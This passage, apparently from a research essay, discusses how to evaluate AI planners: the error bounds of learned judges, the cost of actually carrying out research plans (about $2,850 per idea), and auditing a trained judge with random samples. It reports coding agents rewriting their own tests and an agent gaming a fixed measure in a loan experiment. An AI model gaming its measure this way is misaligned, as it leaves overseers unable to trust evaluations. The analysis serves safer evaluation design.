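where ε is at least as large as the share of outputs on which the solver's verdict is wrong about the original task, and δ is the error in predicting the solver. This is reassuring if both are small. But ε depends on what the model writes, so training can increase it by making weakened goals more common. A low rate before training doesn't guarantee a low rate afterwards.

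Carrying out a plan is therefore a much better test when someone other than the planner has set the goal and the measure. Coding agents that rewrite their own tests exploit their control over the measure. An agent can still game a fixed measure, as one did in MONA's loan experiment.

The other drawback is cost. Trying three plans in a simulated household takes only some extra computing, but carrying out research plans is far more expensive. Si and colleagues paid people $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out an idea, and $50 for each review, which comes to about $2,850 per idea before computing costs. During training, Goel and colleagues compared eight plans at a time for the same goal. At those rates, carrying out one group of eight would cost about $23,000, and a single pass through all 6,872 goals would cost more than $150 million. AI agents can now do much of the programming, so computer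 experiments should be getting cheaper. That doesn't help much with medical studies, where a bad plan could also hurt patients.

Si and colleagues suggest an option that needs fewer resources, which is to train a judge on the results of past projects to predict how well new plans would work. Such a judge would at least have learned from results instead of first impressions. But its training data would cover only the kinds of plans that people had already tried, and a planner trained against it would soon start to write other kinds. Designers could carry out a small random sample of the new plans from time to time, and stop training the planner if the judge's predictions began to fail.
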